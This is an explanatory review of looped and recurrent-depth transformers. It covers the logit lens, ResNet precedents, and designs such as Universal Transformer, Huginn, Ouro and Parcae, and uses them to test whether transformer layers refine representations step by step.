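# Looped and recurrent-depth transformers as tests of whether transformer layers refine a representation step by step

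## What is iterative refinement, and how can a looped transformer test it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. It computes these probabilities by passing the input through a series of layers, often several dozen. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs once. A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next.

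Since about 2016, some researchers have held that many layers of a deep network refine the same representation step by step, with an early layer producing a rough estimate and later layers improving it. This is hard to check in an ordinary network because every layer has different weights, so researchers can only infer whether two layers do similar work. A looped transformer repeats one operation, so researchers can see what repetition achieves and compare it with an ordinary network.

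### The residual stream and the logit lens

Inside a transformer each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state before layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. $F_\ell$ has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a small network that works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called the running vector the residual stream. It is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

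The additive form suits refinement because a layer can make a small correction by adding a small vector, or add almost nothing if it has no correction to make. But the additive form doesn't force layers to refine. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the stream has many dimensions, and that a layer can use some of them to pass information to a much later layer without changing the current guess.

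Since the state keeps the same size from start to finish, one can take it from the middle of the network and pass it straight to the final output layer. This is the logit lens, a technique from 2020:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. These scores show what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

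The logit lens does not work equally well on every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top reading in more than half the layers was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some words over others by a wide margin until the very end. This may be partly because different layers encode the same information in different directions of the vector. The tuned lens therefore fits a linear correction for each layer, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, before applying the output layer, and its readings are much closer to the final prediction. The fitted correction might, however, extract information that the model never uses. To check this, Belrose and colleagues removed directions from the state and found that those that influenced the lens most also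 tended to influence the model's output most.

### A stack and a loop

In an ordinary transformer, as *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) notes, computation and stored weights grow together, because every further layer brings its own parameters. A looped transformer separates the two. If $G$ stands for the shared block, the group of layers whose weights the model reuses, then

$$h^{(r+1)} = G(h^{(r)})$$

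and one application of $G$ is one loop. The number of layer applications in a whole forward pass, counting every reuse, is the unrolled depth. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, for instance, ran a block of four layers six times, which gives an unrolled depth of 24 with the weights of four layers. Another of their models had four unshared layers before the loops (a prelude), a four-layer block that ran four times, and four unshared layers afterwards (a coda). Its unrolled depth is also 24, but it stores twelve layers. The Universal Transformer is an early looped design; of two recent language models, Huginn has a prelude and coda while Ouro repeats its full stack, as *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes.

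### Where the idea came from

The idea of refinement across layers comes from image recognition. In 2015, residual networks (ResNets) made it practical to train networks with a hundred or more layers. Their blocks have the form $h + F(h)$, as transformer layers do. The standard account of deep learning held that each layer computes a new, more abstract representation, from edges to shapes to objects. If so, removing a layer should make the network fail.

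Removing any layer of VGG, an older 15-layer network, raised its error on a ten-class image test to about 90%, which is no better than guessing. Removing a layer from a ResNet usually did little harm, and the error of a 110-layer ResNet rose only gradually as experimenters shuffled more of its layers.

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, offered an explanation that started from algebra. Give every block of a ResNet the same weights and it becomes

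$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K(h_{t-1})$$

which is exactly a shallow recurrent network, one that feeds its state back into itself, run for as many steps as the ResNet has blocks. Part of their interest was biological. The main visual pathway of the primate brain has about half a dozen areas in series, while the deepest ResNets had over a thousand layers, and recurrence within each area could account for the gap. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their weight-sharing ResNets kept most of the accuracy of the unshared versions. They conjectured that deep networks in general owe their success to approximating recurrent computation. The experiments did not reach that far: they showed that networks trained with shared weights work well, and left open whether the layers of the unshared networks resembled one another.

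Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, looked at an ordinary trained network. They proposed that the blocks within one stage of a ResNet (a run of blocks whose states have the same dimensions) all estimate the same features. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is heading for, then the error should average zero over the inputs:

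$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

They ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ResNet with four stages. The mean error was close to zero in three of the stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage underestimated its targets. These results support iterative refinement less than they appear to, because the true target $A_i$ is unknown and each stage's own last output stands in for it. Measured this way, a random walk would also show a zero mean error and a shrinking spread, because fewer steps remain before the end.

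The most direct measurement came from Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Write $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, when the final classifier reads state $h$. If the updates are small, a first-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

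Training lowers the left side, which can happen if each update $F_j$ points against the gradient, so that each block reduces the loss slightly. This argument constrains only the sum, so a single block could still raise the loss. In four kinds of ResNet, however, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at every block, most clearly in the later ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, and removing them made performance collapse. Most later blocks made small changes, and removing any one of them had little effect on performance.

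Jastrzębski and colleagues also argued that a truly iterative procedure must apply the same function each time, and they tried to make their networks do so. They first shared weights among the later blocks of a 110-layer ResNet, but the activations grew explosively with each repetition, and the network did worse on new images than an unshared 38-layer network with a similar number of parameters. They then gave each repetition its own normalisation, the operation that rescales activations. This brought test error on CIFAR-10 to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for the unshared 110-layer network, which has about three times the parameters. Liao and Poggio had also needed separate normalisation at each step, so the successful networks in both studies repeated almost, but not exactly, the same function.

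### Three claims that can come apart

These papers all concern iteration, but each tested something different. The claim that layers refine a representation step by step can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Gradual improvement is the claim that each layer or loop brings the state nearer to the final answer. In terms of the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell+1}) < \mathcal{L}(h_\ell)$$

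on average over inputs. It would count against the claim if readings stayed at chance through most of the network and then jumped to the right answer near the end, provided the lens is known to work on that model. For transformers there is direct evidence in favour. Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, and at every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. It was also small, never above 0.05 in size. That is far more than chance would produce in a space of eight million dimensions, but it leaves each update nearly at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most of what a layer adds must therefore serve some other purpose, such as preparing material for later layers.

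Repeated operation is the claim that successive layers perform nearly the same function, so that one set of weights could serve for all. There would have to be a single function $F$ such that, for every layer in the range,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_\ell(h_\ell) - F(h_\ell)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. If replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour ruined the output, that would count against it. Similar states before and after a layer are not enough to establish the claim, as Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, stress: layers can arrive at similar representations by quite different computations. When each update is small compared with the stream, neighbouring states will look alike whatever the layers do. Their own hypothesis, about transformers that process images, is a looser version in which depth divides into a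 few phases, each with its own repeated block.

Convergence is the claim that repetition approaches a state which further repetition hardly changes:

$$\lVert h^{(r+1)} - h^{(r)}\rVert \to 0, \qquad h^{*} = G(h^{*})$$

The state $h^{*}$ is a fixed point of the shared block. Step lengths that level off well above zero would be evidence against convergence, and so would a state that keeps cycling from loop to loop. Movement between layers within a loop would not be evidence against it, because each layer can have its own fixed point. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern in many looped models, where the state comes to follow the same path in every loop. Convergence in this sense has no literal meaning for an ordinary transformer, because no block repeats. The nearest equivalent is that late layers change the state or the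 prediction very little.

A task from *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) illustrates how a looped block can repeat one operation without gradually improving its answer or converging. The model receives a set of nodes, each pointing to one next node, and must name the node eight steps from a given starting node. Suppose the nodes form a ring of ten and the block moves one node forward per loop. It repeats the same operation each time, but a reading after any loop before the eighth gives a wrong node, so the answer does not gradually improve. The state does not converge either, because a ninth loop moves it past the answer, and it does not return there until the eighteenth.

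Conversely, the layers in a stack can be quite different and still each lower the loss. Convergence alone is weak evidence of refinement, since a block that halves its input every time converges to zero whatever the input was. Kapl and colleagues found that an ordinary model can look more settled at the end than looped models do. On a task of tracking the values of variables, the readings of an ordinary 24-layer model levelled off earlier than those of two looped models with the same unrolled depth, which kept improving into the late layers.

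Researchers often compare iterative refinement with the circuit hypothesis, the idea that particular components of a network do specialised jobs along distinct pathways. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) describe the two as non-competing in *Is One Layer Enough?*. That seems right if refinement means gradual improvement, since specialised parts can each improve a prediction. The two are harder to reconcile if refinement means that all layers do the same thing and each specialised part occurs in only one layer.

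### What a loop can show about a stack

A looped transformer uses the same weights in every loop, so it repeats the same function by design. The design doesn't guarantee gradual improvement or convergence, but researchers can test for the first by reading the state after each loop and for the second by tracking how far the state moves. Repeating the same function also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because the same weights can do different things to different states, much as a computer program can take different branches on different inputs. In the graph task, *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* found that the algorithm could change from loop to loop within a single model.

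If a looped model matches an ordinary stack of equal unrolled depth, then repetition can be enough for the task, but this doesn't show that the ordinary stack repeats anything. Similarly, a calculator that multiplies by repeated addition gives the same products as one that looks them up in a table.

A looped model that performs worse than the ordinary stack is also hard to interpret, because it has fewer parameters and may be able to store fewer facts. Kapl and colleagues found that looped models usually trailed the full ordinary model on knowledge questions at equal unrolled depth, which they connect with the number of distinct parameters. Training can also fail, as it did when the shared ResNet's activations exploded.

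Evidence about a trained network's layers has to come from those layers. One approach is to try to rewrite the network as a loop. Jacobs and colleagues require the looped copy to use the same amount of compute as the original and to match its state after every layer, not only its final output. A copy that reaches the right answer through different intermediate states therefore fails. Success would still show only that a loop can approximate the original layers, and the approximation is less informative the larger its error.

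The other approach is to run some layers of a trained model again. If a layer performs a refinement step, a second pass should refine the state a little further, or barely change it if it has nearly settled. If the layer does a job that needs doing only once, the second pass gives it a kind of input it never received in training, and the output should get worse. In an early attempt, Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained ResNet for 20 extra steps. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. Accuracy on borderline test images then rose from 43% to 53%, though there were only about 51 such images and the loss on the full test set got worse. Failure in this test is therefore ambiguous, because a repeated layer may do harm only because the state has grown too large, even if its operation is the right one.

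Some experimenters train the model further so that it can adapt to the repetition, but the extra training may then account for any gain. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, control for this by comparing the looped model with a copy trained without the loop, on the same data and for the same number of steps.

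## How are looped transformers built and trained?

Looped transformers differ in which layers repeat, what the shared block receives at each loop, how many loops the model runs, and which loops' outputs the training loss includes. These choices affect what a looped model can show about iterative refinement, because some of them build in the behaviour researchers want to test for.

### One forward pass

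The model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. The prelude, if the design has one, then processes these vectors. Here $e$ denotes the prelude's output, or the embedding vectors themselves if there is no prelude.

The shared block then needs a starting state. In the simplest design this is $e$ itself, and each loop receives only the output of the loop before:

$$h^{(0)} = e, \qquad h^{(r+1)} = G(h^{(r)})$$

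Here the input reaches later loops only through the state, so if a loop erases some detail of the question, no later loop can recover it. The alternative is input injection, in which the model feeds $e$ into the shared block again at every loop:

$$h^{(r+1)} = G(h^{(r)}, e)$$

The block can add the two vectors, $h^{(r)} + e$, or concatenate them and use a learned matrix $W$ to map the result back to the normal size, $W[h^{(r)}; e]$. After the last loop, $R$, the vector $h^{(R)}$ goes through the coda (if there is one) and then to the output layer.

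In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) justify input injection by comparing it to gradient descent, the standard procedure for minimising a function in small steps. To find the $x$ that minimises $(x-y)^2$ for a given number $y$, each step moves $x$ a little towards $y$, so the rule for the step has to contain $y$. Without $y$ in the rule, the result could depend on the data only through the starting value of $x$.

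Looped transformers also differ in which layers they repeat. Huginn repeats a middle block, and Ouro repeats the full stack. You, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, mention a design named Loopies, which repeats individual layers. Geiping and colleagues chose the middle block for Huginn because earlier studies of ordinary transformers had found the first and last layers noticeably different from the rest, and the middle layers largely interchangeable. Their architecture therefore already assumes that the middle layers of ordinary transformers do similar work.

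### Universal Transformer: one layer and a halting rule

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, repeated a single layer. Their model has an encoder, which reads the input text, and a decoder, which writes the output, and each has its own repeated layer. Before every loop the model adds a fixed vector to the state:

$$h^{(r+1)} = G(h^{(r)} + P^{(r+1)})$$

The vector $P$ encodes the token's position in the text and the loop number. The loop number lets the layer act differently at loop two than at loop five, which makes the model a weaker test of repeated operation. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving their shared block the loop number, but dropped it because the models could not run for more loops than they had in training.

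Some words are more ambiguous than others, so Dehghani and colleagues let the number of loops vary by token. They used adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016 for recurrent networks. After each loop, a small learned function outputs a halting probability for each token, and the model adds it to that token's running total. A token stops when its total passes a threshold just below one, or when it reaches a maximum number of loops. For instance, a token with halting probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 would stop after the third loop. The model then copies the token's state forward unchanged, so that tokens still in the loop can attend to it.

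On bAbI, a set of questions about short stories, the model averaged 2.3 loops per token when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, the halting model averaged 8.2 loops and reached a perplexity of 142 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Models with a fixed eight or nine loops had perplexities of 202 and 239, so the number of loops alone does not explain the gain. But halting made translation results slightly worse.

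According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), many later versions of the Universal Transformer left out halting, partly because adaptive computation time trains unstably and depends heavily on a setting that trades accuracy against computation.

### Huginn: random starts and random loop counts

Huginn is the 3.5-billion-parameter language model that Geiping and colleagues trained on about 800 billion tokens. It has two prelude layers, a shared block of four layers, and two coda layers. The starting state contains no information about the text, because the model fills it with random numbers:

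$$h^{(0)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Huginn starts the loop from a random state, which is meant to make the final state independent of the starting point. The block must therefore get all its information about the question from input injection. Huginn concatenates the embedded input $e$ with the state and applies a learned matrix. Adding the two worked equally well in small models, but concatenating them worked best at scale.

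The number of loops is also random during training. Geiping and colleagues drew it from a distribution with a mean of about 32, where most draws are below the mean and a few are far above it. Sequences processed together use the same number of loops, because otherwise some processors would sit idle while others finished.

Training a network normally means working backwards through the whole computation to find how each weight affected the error, which requires storing the intermediate states. Huginn's backward pass covers only the last eight loops, which limits memory use no matter how many loops are run. In a long run, the early loops don't contribute directly to the weight updates, but they still benefit from them because all loops share the same weights. The prelude's weights are also updated, since its output enters each of the last eight loops. Geiping and colleagues note that this shortcut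 approximates methods that train a network at its fixed point. The approximation should be best when the state has nearly settled before the last eight loops begin.

Two training runs failed before one succeeded. In the first, the states of all the tokens in a sequence became nearly identical. In the second, the shared block learned to ignore its incoming state, and the model predicted text as well with one loop as with 32. The successful run normalised the state before and after each part of a layer and used a much lower learning rate, so each training step changed the weights less.

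The run that ignored its state shows why repeated operation and convergence are not enough to establish refinement. If the block computes its output from $e$ alone, it performs the same operation on every loop and reaches a fixed point after the first, without refining anything.

### Ouro: an output after every loop

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used a simpler architecture. Their Ouro models repeat the whole stack of layers four times, with no prelude, coda or input injection. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48. Both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The first phase of training used eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four. At the same point, they made the larger model by duplicating the 24 partly trained layers.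 Similarity between layers in Ouro-2.6B could therefore come partly from this copying.

Ouro's distinctive feature is deep supervision. The output layer reads the state after every loop, and each reading contributes to the training loss. An exit gate, a small function of the state, determines how much each one contributes. After loop $t$ it outputs $\lambda_t$, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop $t$ is then

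$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1-\lambda_j)$$

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the four stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. When the model is in use, it stops once the cumulative probability reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this example would stop after the second loop.

If $\ell_t$ is the prediction loss after loop $t$, the training objective for each token is

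$$\sum_{t} p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly. Without this term, training tends to push all the probability onto the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight. They then receive more training and improve further, which attracts still more weight.

Zhu and colleagues then froze the language model and trained only the gate. They measured how much each extra loop reduced the loss on each token, and trained the gate to continue only when the reduction was large enough. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this raised accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 loops. A rule that uses no learned gate and stops when the state has moved less than a set distance came within one or two points of the gate's accuracy.

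During the first stage of training, Ouro's gate both learns when to stop and sets how strongly each loop's output is trained. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these roles in small models that solve modular arithmetic problems. They trained the loops with fixed loss weights, then applied simple stopping rules based on prediction confidence. These rules often matched or beat learned gates. Popescu and colleagues also fitted new gates to trained, frozen models, and the results suggested that joint training had produced less useful states and that a more complex gate would not fix this. On the released Ouro models, the original gates were competitive with simple rules but not always better.

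Another difficulty, according to You et al., is that Ouro is trained at full depth, so a model that stops early runs under conditions that were absent from its training. Early stopping also saves no computation if the software runs every loop anyway. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, found that Ouro's released code computes all the loops before it selects an output.

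### Parcae: limiting what carries over

Both Huginn and Ouro ran into unstable training. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced one cause to the way a looped model combines its state with the injected input. They rewrote the update as

$$h^{(r+1)} = \bar{A}h^{(r)} + \bar{B}e + \bar{R}(h^{(r)}, e)$$

The carry-over matrix $\bar{A}$ sets how much of the old state passes directly into the next loop, $\bar{B}$ sets how much of the input enters, and $\bar{R}$ represents everything else the transformer layers do.

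The problem appears even when the state is a single number $h$ that starts at zero and is updated by $h \leftarrow ah + 1$ on each loop. If $a = 1$, the state grows by one per loop and reaches 100 after 100 loops. If $a = 1.1$, it reaches about 138,000 after the same number of loops. If $a = 0.9$, it levels off at 10. Adding the input to the state corresponds to $a = 1$, while Huginn's method of joining them allows training to produce any matrix, including one that makes the state grow exponentially.

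Parcae forces $\bar{A}$ to be diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own carry-over factor, and it keeps every factor between zero and one. The argument for this ignores $\bar{R}$, so it cannot guarantee that the full model is stable, but it does match what happened in training. Training converged in runs where the largest eigenvalue of the learned carry-over matrix stayed below one in size, and diverged in the others. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates. The unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest, a version with extra normalisation at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five.

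Parcae otherwise resembles Huginn, with a prelude, a coda, a random starting state and random loop counts. It also normalises $e$ before injecting it, which prevented loss spikes late in training. Its backward pass covers half the average number of loops. The design itself makes the old state fade, so a Parcae model that settles is weaker evidence that training favours convergence than an unconstrained model that settles.

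### Unrolled depth and cost

For a model with $p$ prelude layers, $s$ layers in its shared block, $c$ coda layers and $R$ loops, the unrolled depth is

$$p + sR + c$$

Huginn at 16 loops applies $2 + 4 \times 16 + 2 = 68$ layers, and Ouro-2.6B applies $48 \times 4 = 192$. A smaller model in *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) repeats a block of five layers four times between two prelude and two coda layers.

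| Model | Loops | Stored layers | Unrolled depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gated Recurrent Transformer | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| Huginn | 16 | 8 | 68 |
| Huginn | 32 | 8 | 132 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 48 | 192 |

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, with about 1.5 billion in the shared block, another 1.5 billion in the prelude and coda, and 0.5 billion in the embedding. An ordinary model with 68 layers of the same size would need about 26 billion.

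Looping saves almost no computation, because applying a layer takes the same amount whether its weights are new or reused. At 32 loops, Huginn uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Input injection adds a little more. The projection and gate that Hegazy and colleagues run at each loop add, by their formula, at most about 7% to the computation for the 24-layer example in the table.

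Looping doesn't by itself reduce the memory needed for attention. While generating text, a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at each layer, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. A shared layer receives a different state at each loop, so it produces different keys and values each time. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice and needs as much key-value memory as an ordinary model with 44 layers. Its developers halved the memory by sharing keys and values between the loops, but the model performed worse.

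Sharing keys and values between loops harms other models less. Ouro can generate text using only the last loop's keys and values, with almost no effect on its 78.9% accuracy on grade-school maths problems. Using only the first loop's keys and values lowers accuracy to 18.7%. Ouro still needs a separate set for every loop while reading the prompt. Huginn can reuse four sets across all its loops with no loss on a conversation test. Geiping and colleagues explain that the keys and values are compatible because the same weights produce them all.

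Loops also take time, since each must wait for the one before. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, trained coding models with a design that avoids most of this delay. Each token receives the preceding token's state from the previous loop, so different loops can run at once for different tokens. But a token's state no longer feeds directly into its own next state, which makes the loops a less direct test of whether one representation improves step by step.

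### How training shapes the evidence

Deep supervision trains the model to make predictions from the state after every loop, so the output layer can read each of those states. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test where guessing scores 25%, Ouro-1.4B gets 64% after one loop, 80% after two, 83% after three and 84% after four. Huginn gets only 35% after one loop, compared with 70% after 32. The comparison is rough, because one loop of Ouro contains 24 layers and one loop of Huginn only four, and Ouro's prompt also included worked examples. But Huginn's training almost never stopped after a single loop, so its output layer got little training in reading that state.

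This makes Ouro convenient to study, but its gradual improvement is only weak evidence about ordinary transformers, because Ouro was trained to produce a good answer after every loop. An ordinary transformer's loss usually applies only to its final output, so the model isn't explicitly trained to improve its intermediate predictions steadily.

Random loop counts have a similar but looser effect. The model computes only one output in each run, but which loop comes last varies across runs. Hegazy and colleagues draw the count uniformly from one to the maximum, and describe this as training every exit point. Prairie and colleagues compared drawing one count for each group of sequences with drawing a separate count for each sequence, in a small model trained for an average of eight loops. Separate counts lowered the loss after one loop from 8.99 to 3.38, while the loss after eight loops stayed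 close to 2.97.

A model trained with random loop counts also has to keep a correct answer through further loops. In the earlier ring example, the block that moves one node per loop would solve the task perfectly with a fixed count of eight, but random counts would penalise it for stopping short or overshooting. They favour a block that finds the answer quickly and then stays there. If such a model converges, the training recipe may be responsible, and a fixed count might have produced a different algorithm for the same task.

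Input injection reduces the need for the state to preserve the question, which leaves more room for intermediate results. It also makes it possible for the state to settle at a point that depends on the question even when it starts from random numbers, and its effect on stability is a subject of its own. However, a change between loops may then reflect the injected input as well as the previous state. The gate that Hegazy and colleagues add complicates measurements further. It mixes the old state with the block's output,

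$$h^{(r+1)} = g \odot h^{(r)} + (1-g) \odot o^{(r+1)}$$

where $o$ is that output, $g$ contains a number between zero and one for each entry of the state, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training begins with $g$ at about 0.98, so each loop at first replaces only about 2% of the state. Small changes from loop to loop in such a model may come from the gate, even if the block's own output is very different from the state it received.

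## Can one repeated block match a stack of different layers?

The answer depends on what is held equal between the looped model and the ordinary model. Researchers can give the two the same number of stored weights, the same unrolled depth or the same amount of computation, and a looped model often does better than the ordinary one under one of these conditions and worse under another. In the cleanest tests, researchers train both models from scratch, because a loop added to an already trained model reuses weights that were trained for a single pass.

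### Equal weights, equal depth and equal compute

Sukthanker and Cameron made all three comparisons with small language models, measuring prediction loss in nats, where lower is better. An ordinary model with 113 million parameters, trained on 1.5 billion tokens, reached a loss of 3.308. A looped model with the same number of parameters reached 3.289 on the same text, but looping raised the training compute by 22%. A 16-layer ordinary model that used as much compute per token as the looped one did better, at 3.268. Training the original model on 22% more text, instead of looping, lowered its loss to 3.250.

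A looped model does more computation than an ordinary transformer with the same number of stored weights. If the looped model performs better, that shows that another pass through the same layers is useful, but not whether a pass through different layers would have helped more. If it performs worse, that would mean the extra passes did harm, which would count against the idea that the block performs a step worth repeating.

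Comparing a looped model with an ordinary model of the same unrolled depth and layer size is the closest test of the claim that layers repeat one operation, because only the ordinary model's layers can differ from each other. One block is enough for the task if the looped model performs as well. If it performs worse, differences between layers help, even if only because they let the model store more facts.

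In an equal-compute comparison, the ordinary model can use its compute for wider layers or more text as well as for more layers. If it wins because it trained on more text, as the 3.250 model did, the result reflects how efficiently looping uses compute and is not evidence about whether layers repeat one another. This comparison is easy to confuse with one at equal unrolled depth, because models with equal unrolled depth also use nearly equal compute when they have the same width and train on the same text.

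Jared Kaplan and colleagues tested recurrent models with shared weights in their 2020 study of how language models improve with size. As Hegazy and colleagues recount, these models did better than ordinary ones at equal parameters but worse at equal compute. Most later results match, though the deficit at equal compute varies widely with the task and the design.

### Problems that need many steps

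Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested looped models that run a block of $k$ layers $L$ times. They compared each one with an ordinary $k$-layer model, which has the same number of stored weights, and an ordinary $kL$-layer model, which has the same unrolled depth.

In one task, the models added as many as 32 three-digit numbers and had to give the total without writing any intermediate steps. On sums of 32 numbers, an ordinary 12-layer model got every answer right. A one-layer model got none right, but one that ran its layer 12 times got 99.6% right. A two-layer model got 38.8% right when it ran its layers once, compared with 99.5% when it ran them six times.

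Another task used strings of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet. The model had to find the previous occurrence of the last letter, read the letter that followed it, and continue from there for 32 hops. A model with six different layers scored 99.6%, one with a single layer scored 49.0%, and one that ran a single layer six times scored 99.5%. Six loops are too few to make 32 hops one at a time, so the looped model presumably joined short chains of hops into longer ones.

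The third task resembled school arithmetic, with quantities defined in terms of one another. An eight-layer model scored 73.2%. A single layer scored 24.5% when run once, 52.3% when run twice, 69.9% when run four times and 73.2% when run eight times.

On these problems, one block can replace a stack of different layers. They suit looping because each has a short algorithm that repeats a step. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can combine $n$ elements of a mathematical group, a task that generalises modular addition, in a number of loops that grows only with $\log n$.

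They also proved that a looped model with a somewhat larger shared block can simulate an ordinary model that has only a few distinct layers. This weakens the case that the ordinary model's layers repeat one operation, since a shared block can contain several different layers' computations and use a different part on each pass.

### From puzzles to language

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The full ordinary model had 24 layers and a billion parameters. They tested factual recall with closed-book questions, which come without a source text, and reading comprehension with open-book questions, which include one. They also used maths word problems and a set of "reasoning primitives", in which the model follows short chains of variable assignments. For example, given $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=a$ and $d=b$, the model must work out $d$.

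| Layers | Stored layers | Perplexity | Closed-book (%) | Open-book (%) | Maths (%) | Primitives (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24, once | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12, once | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, twice | 12 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4, then 4 run four times, then 4 | 12 | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4, once | 4 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
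| 4, six times | 4 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Every looped model had better perplexity than the ordinary model with the same stored weights and worse perplexity than the 24-layer model. To compare tasks, Saunshi and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between those two ordinary models looping closed:

$$\frac{\text{looped} - \text{shallow}}{\text{deep} - \text{shallow}}$$

For models that looped their whole stack, the figure was 34% to 48% for perplexity, 37% to 58% for closed-book questions, 56% to 72% for open-book questions, and 77% to 282% for maths. The 282% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two ordinary models in that comparison were only 2.6 points apart.

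The most striking result was on the reasoning primitives, where four layers run six times beat 24 different layers by more than nine points. These problems require at most one intermediate step, so the 24-layer model had more than enough depth to solve them. Its lower score suggests that it learned a worse method from ordinary text, and that weight sharing led the looped model to learn a better one.

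*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with a different kind of loop. The looped model had 12 layers and about 200 million parameters, and each layer could run up to three times before passing its state on. Each layer's output was an average of the states after each run, weighted by a learned halting rule. The comparison model used equal compute and had 36 different layers.

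On mathematics, Frey and colleagues measured bits per byte, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer's text a higher probability. The ordinary 12-layer model scored 2.163, the 36-layer model 1.801 and the looped model 1.687. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the 36-layer model did best with 52.3%, followed by the looped model with 50.1% and the 12-layer model with 47.7%. Allowing up to seven runs per layer improved the mathematics score only to 1.659 and did not improve the everyday-knowledge score. They caution that bits per byte is not accuracy, so the gain in mathematics may not mean that the model solved more problems.

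The halting rule learned to run later layers more times than early ones, though the training objective neither rewarded nor penalised extra runs. The model also began using the extra runs only after it had become fairly good at predicting text. If every layer performed the same refinement step, there would be no obvious reason for repetition to help late layers more. The pattern is consistent with early layers doing something that is needed only once.

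### What one loop is worth

Comparing single pairs of models shows little about how the deficit changes with size. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models, mostly to measure the value of a loop as a single number. All had an unrolled depth of 20. The looped ones had two prelude layers, two coda layers and a shared block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times, respectively.

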